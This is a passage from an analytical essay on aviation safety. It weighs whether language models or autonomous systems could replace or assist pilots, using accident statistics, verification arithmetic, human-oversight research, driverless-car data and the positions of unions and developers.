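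However, accident data do not include the accidents that crews prevent. Replacing the crew saves lives only if

a > b + (1 − g) × s

where, per million flights, a is the number of fatal accidents that crews cause, b is the number that the automation would cause, and s is the number that crews now prevent. The automation would prevent a share g of those by itself.

The answer depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a joint study by the FAA and the airline industry, found a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, or 200,000 in every million. If one in 100,000 of these malfunctions would destroy the aircraft with no pilot on board, s is 2, about twelve times a. For replacing the crew to save lives, the automation would then have to prevent more than 92% of those accidents, even if it made no errors of its own. If the share is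 one in 10 million, s is 0.02, and replacing the crew would save lives as long as the automation caused fewer than 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, even if it prevented none of the accidents due to malfunctions.

Both shares are guesses, and airlines rarely collect the data needed to measure them. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that any safety estimate for autonomous aircraft is "incomplete and inherently suspect" until researchers understand what people contribute.

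Even if regulators adopted the human standard, a developer would need about 19 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than 0.16 fatal accidents per million flights. That is roughly five months of the world's airline traffic. Language models are very far from meeting this standard, since even the best one in AeroCopilotBench completed fewer than three-quarters of its simulated emergencies.

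The human standard is much easier to beat in private flying. General aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in the United States. A system could show that it does better by flying 300,000 hours without a fatal accident, which 300 aircraft could do in a year at 1,000 hours each. For a fair comparison, the flights would have to be similar to those of human pilots in weather, length and terrain. If they were, a regulator could reasonably approve a system for small private aircraft years before approving it for airliners.

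Passengers bear the risk in either case, but they can't make these comparisons and depend on the regulator to make them. The regulator's trust in the evidence therefore matters here, not the passengers' trust in the aircraft.

### Narrow tasks and guarded models

A language model may not need to be reliable in general if its task is narrow, such as transcribing controllers' altitude instructions. Each instruction has a correct transcription, so testers could check the model's output on 3 million recordings. If it made no errors, they could be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a million, provided the recordings have the same mix of accents, radio noise and phrasing as real flights.

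A run-time guard can remove the need to verify the model. In the fuel system, for example, a short conventional program could block any command that would leave a running engine without a working pump in a tank that contains fuel. The model might still make a poor choice of pump, but it could not starve an engine as long as the fuel gauges were right.

Guards are harder to write when every option may be dangerous. In 2015, one engine of TransAsia Airways flight 235 lost power after take-off from Taipei. The crew shut down the other engine, which was working, and 43 people died. A guard that prevented the shutdown of the only working engine would have blocked that mistake. But if that engine had also been on fire, engineers would have needed to write and test a rule beforehand for choosing between a fire and a loss of all power.

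The objection therefore succeeds where engineers can specify the dangerous outcomes in advance and measure them independently, and the system can reach a safe state in time. The revised conclusion should be that language models must not now control functions whose failure can kill unless a verified limit contains their errors. The regulator then has to trust the evidence for the limit, and the pilots' opinion of the model hardly matters.

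Some developers of pilotless aircraft already seem to have accepted this. "We don't use AI on the airplane," says Robert Rose, who runs Reliable Robotics, in an article from NBAA, an American business-aviation association. The article describes using machine learning during development to inform conventional algorithms, which make the decisions in flight. Wisk, a developer of pilotless air taxis, describes its decision-making software as "logic-driven" and deterministic. Deterministic software can still be consistently wrong, as MCAS was when its sensor failed, but engineers can trace what it will do. Language models could help write such software without flying the aircraft, because engineers can verify the code before installation.

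### What people's trust can show

Distrust can also cause deaths, as it may have done at Überlingen, and a crew that ignored good advice from a language model might make a similar mistake. This is a good reason to trust a system that has proved reliable, but people's trust in a system is not evidence that it is reliable.

Wide use is a more serious objection. If a model often failed, its millions of users would presumably notice, so their continued trust suggests that it is reliable. How strongly it suggests this depends on the ratio

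P(people trust the system if it is reliable) ÷ P(people trust it if it is not)

If the ratio is 1, their trust carries no information. The experiments by Jones and colleagues allow a rough estimate of it, based on how many students switched to the model's answer. The ratio was about 3 among students who learned the right answers and about 0.8, not clearly different from 1, among those who did not.

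People's trust in a system is therefore some evidence of its reliability if they find out whether it was right, but possibly none if they don't. Even the ratio of 3 comes from comparing a perfect adviser with one that was always wrong. Rare failures are much harder to learn about, because most users never see one. An airline could pool its crews' reports, but it would then have a service record and wouldn't need to ask how much the crews trust the system.

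Overtrust alone is not a good reason to keep a system out of an aircraft. A passenger who believes that Garmin Autoland cannot fail overtrusts it, but that belief does not affect how well Autoland lands the aircraft. Overtrust is dangerous when safety depends on what the overtrusting person does. A pilot may stop checking the system, for example, or an airline may cut training because it expects the system to compensate. If a regulator overtrusts a manufacturer's assumptions, it may approve a design that no pilot can make safe.

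Passengers' trust mainly determines whether they buy a ticket. EASA's framework for AI lists public confidence under ethics and societal acceptance, separately from the evidence that a system performs its function.

### How often crews correct malfunctions

Airline crews routinely deal with faults, which is the best reason to think a human supervisor could make up for an imperfect system. The working group's 20% figure comes from safety audits of normal airline flights. In the same audits, almost 60% of flights had bad weather, and only one in ten went as the crew had originally entered it into the flight computer. Crews handled nearly all of this safely.

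Malfunctions were a threat in over half of the major incidents that the working group reviewed, but a factor in only 15% of the accidents. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reports that the group studied 26 accidents, so 15% is about four. The group regards the incidents as cases where pilots successfully handled the malfunction. That is probably right, although an event often counts as an incident rather than an accident because it ended well, whatever the reason.

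The 20% counts flights on which a malfunction posed some threat that the crew had to manage. Most malfunctions would not have destroyed the aircraft, so the figure does not mean that pilots prevent a crash on one flight in five. Crews also do not always help. The working group found errors in manual flying in over 60% of the accident reports, including cases in which pilots failed to take control after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected.

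*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) analysed 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. One was Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330 that developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic in 2001. The crew saw that one side had less fuel and opened a valve to balance the tanks, which sent fuel from the other side towards the leak. Both engines eventually stopped, and the pilots glided to an airfield in the Azores. All 306 people on board survived.

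The crew made the emergency worse, then saved everyone on board. A prompt from a language model to check for a fuel leak could have helped them a great deal, but a recommendation to balance the tanks would have reinforced their mistake. Sarter and colleagues chose accidents in which crews had succeeded, so their cases show what pilots can do but not how often they do it.

Another difference is that a failed pump usually triggers a warning, and the crew then has a checklist to follow, whereas nothing alerts them when a language model gives a wrong answer about a pump. Chandra and colleagues found that pilots have difficulty recognising and diagnosing some malfunctions, and deciding when to stop troubleshooting and start planning to land elsewhere. A confident but wrong diagnosis from a language model could lead them to make that decision too early.

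Crews can therefore handle announced faults very well and still be poor at noticing plausible errors. In the 1998 simulator study, professional pilots missed about half of the automation's unannounced mistakes. Suppose a language model made a potentially fatal error once in 1,000 flight hours. To keep fatal failures to one in a billion hours, the crew could miss only one error in a million. If real crews missed errors a thousand times less often than those in the simulator, they would still miss about 500 times too many.

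Pilots' trust matters most because it affects how carefully they check the system. The airline's trust matters almost as much because the airline decides how often its pilots practise without the system.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's argument about lost practice also concerns the tasks that people keep. Designers can automate only what they know how to specify, so operators are left with the rest. These remaining tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and operators now get little practice even at the ordinary work.

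This description closely fits the cases that Sarter and colleagues expect to require human pilots for the foreseeable future. These include structural damage from a hidden fault, strange behaviour caused by hidden software errors, and so many alerts at once that the crew cannot tell which matter. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, false data led the flight-control computers to push the nose down twice. The pilots recovered and landed, although more than 100 people were hurt. An airline cannot rehearse every such event, so pilots have to work out a response as they go. Sarter and colleagues list military flying among the backgrounds that contributed to good outcomes, which suggests that some of the necessary skill came from outside airline work.

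Bainbridge proposed training as the remedy and did not conclude that automation is a mistake. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators intervene so rarely. The record also shows that the benefits of automation can outweigh the problem she described. A US safety programme that began in 1998 reported that the country's airline fatality rate had fallen by 83% by 2007. Terrain warnings, collision avoidance and other new technology contributed, along with better training and data. But those systems mostly had narrow tasks and their own verification, so their success is weak evidence that pilots could supervise a general-purpose language model equally well.

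In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government decisions. He argues that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of showing that it works, and can blame that person when it fails.

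Airline pilots train for emergencies, face regular tests and share the danger with their passengers, so their supervision should be better than a busy government official's. Yet Boeing did much the same thing in its safety assessment of MCAS, accepting a design with a single sensor because it counted on the pilots.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. An aviation regulator could apply the same rule by crediting a manufacturer only for supervision it has measured. If ordinary crews caught 90% of a system's errors in realistic simulator tests, the manufacturer could count supervision as cutting the danger tenfold, but could not assume that crews would always respond. Such tests would be expensive, and pilots who know they are in a simulator may be unusually alert, so the 90% figure might be too high.

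### Removing the supervisor

If people supervise automation badly, the safest design may be one that needs no supervision. *Why Direct to Autonomy*, from Airbus's Californian innovation centre Acubed, describes two approaches. In the first, a fallback driver or pilot does less and less as the system improves, until it no longer needs one. During this intermediate stage, that person must be able to take over at any moment, and the vehicle must communicate its intentions and limits early enough for them to do so. The second approach skips this stage and develops a system that never needs a fallback. Acubed cites Parasuraman's 1997 work on automation in discussing the problems of the intermediate stage.

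Driverless taxis provide the largest test so far. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
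| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but they are much better than most such figures. Waymo uses crash reports that federal rules require, counts crashes regardless of fault, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also corrects that rate for unreported injury crashes but not for unreported serious ones, so the 95% is probably an underestimate. The improvement is smaller for rear-end injury crashes, which fell by only 48%. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

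Automation that drivers must supervise has a much less impressive record in cars. In April 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which steered and controlled speed while the driver was responsible for watching the road. NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the car hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The same year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that such partial automation prevents crashes. NHTSA's count shows that many drivers failed to watch the road as the design required, but it is not a crash rate, so it does not show whether the cars were more dangerous with Autopilot than without it.

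This comparison favours removing the supervisor, but it does not isolate the supervisor's effect. Waymo's cars have more sensors than Tesla's and operate in limited areas, while Tesla owners used Autopilot on many kinds of road. Waymo also had to make its cars good enough to work without a driver before it could remove one. Taking the driver out of a less capable car would make it more dangerous.

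An airliner that detects a fault has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, whereas a driverless taxi can often stop, although stopping in traffic has its own dangers. An airliner crash can also kill hundreds of people, while a taxi crash endangers only a few, so a city can accept a small fleet of taxis, learn from its crashes and expand it.

Human drivers also crash often enough to make the comparison possible. At the airline rate of one fatal accident in 5 million flights, researchers would need 290 million flights, more than six years of the world's airline traffic, to expect 58 fatal accidents. Waymo's 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour. To support aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about 220 times as many hours, all free of the failure in question.

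Passengers in a driverless taxi don't drive, so overtrusting the car can't make them drive worse. The operator's trust matters more, because the operator decides where and in what weather the cars run. The same would be true of a pilotless aircraft, except that its operator would learn much more slowly from failures.

Removing the pilot from an aircraft may still leave a person supervising it from the ground. In Wisk's plan, one supervisor oversees several air taxis and acts as pilot-in-command of each. The aircraft should handle most events alone, but the supervisor can send one to another landing site or order it to land immediately. Suppose a supervisor has five aircraft and each needs attention 1% of the time. If their problems are independent, there is about a 4% chance that a second aircraft needs help while the supervisor is dealing with the first. But a thunderstorm could affect all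 five at once. If the safety case depends on the supervisor's response, the manufacturer still has to show that one person can respond well enough.

### The best case for each side

Pilots' unions argue that the second pilot is part of the safety system and that nobody has shown how to replace what that pilot does. Francis (2025), writing in *RCO Update* for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents nearly 80,000 pilots, argues that two pilots cross-check, coordinate and decide together in real time, and that this is the last line of defence in a complex system. According to an ALPA lawyer he quotes, Airbus has promoted an A350 with a single pilot in cruise as an answer to fatigue in other parts of the world. ALPA replies that those countries should adopt better rest rules. This is a strong reply if tired crews are the real problem, because better rest would reduce fatigue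 without taking anyone off the flight deck.

The unions do not oppose technology in general. In *Written Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, ALPA's president, Ambrosi (2026), argued for cockpit displays and alerts that would show pilots nearby traffic much earlier. He said the equipment would probably have saved the 67 people who died when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. Existing equipment gave the airliner's crew a general warning about 19 seconds before the collision. The example supports ALPA's preferred use of automation, which is to give pilots better information and leave them in command.

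In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the unions ECA and IFALPA argue that AI systems should offer pilots options, never a single fixed outcome, and show how they chose the options and how confident they are. The unions also want pilots to initiate every action and be able to override any automation that takes input from AI. They say regulators should hold AI to the same certification standard as other aircraft systems, which in their view excludes any system whose reasoning nobody can trace. They think trust should come from certification, understanding and training, and they reject attempts to promote it for its own sake.

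This is largely consistent with the evidence on overtrust, although a displayed confidence figure helps only if it falls when the system is wrong. Offering options is less helpful when there is no time to choose. TCAS gives each crew one instruction because both crews must respond within seconds and in opposite directions. A learned system that did this job better than TCAS would break the unions' rule, so following the rule could lead to deaths.

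Developers of autonomous aircraft argue that pilots are a major source of accidents and that partial automation brings out the weaknesses of both people and machines. Wisk's *Autonomy is the Path to Everyday Aviation* attributes 80% of general aviation accidents to human error and adds that there are too few pilots for the air taxi flights that analysts predict. Much of Wisk's design suits conventional verification because its engineers can build on autopilots and navigation systems with long service records, and its decision software follows written procedures. The case for autonomy is most persuasive for small aircraft on short, fixed routes, where the task is narrow and human pilots have a much worse record than airline crews.

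The 80% figure is a weaker argument than it sounds because it measures the share of accidents that involve human error, not how often pilots prevent accidents. It also comes from general aviation, while Wisk's stated goal is for its air taxis to be as safe as commercial airplanes. To achieve that, they would have to do far better than general aviation pilots.

Both sides have money at stake. Unions protect their members' jobs, and ECA and IFALPA also want pilots to be paid when their flight data is used to train AI systems. The Air Current, an aviation news service, points out that in a small aircraft a pilot earns a salary and fills a seat that a paying passenger could use. These interests are a reason to check each side's figures, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

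The two sides differ most in what evidence could change their minds. Regulators can test whether Wisk meets its goal, even if the testing takes many years. ALPA told a US Senate committee that there was "no technological or procedural pathway today or in the future" that could overcome the risks of removing a pilot. EASA's study gives good support to the claim about today, since it could not show that flying with one pilot in cruise was as safe as flying with two. But there is no good support for the claim about the future, and if regulators accepted it, they would have no reason to look at a better system's test results.
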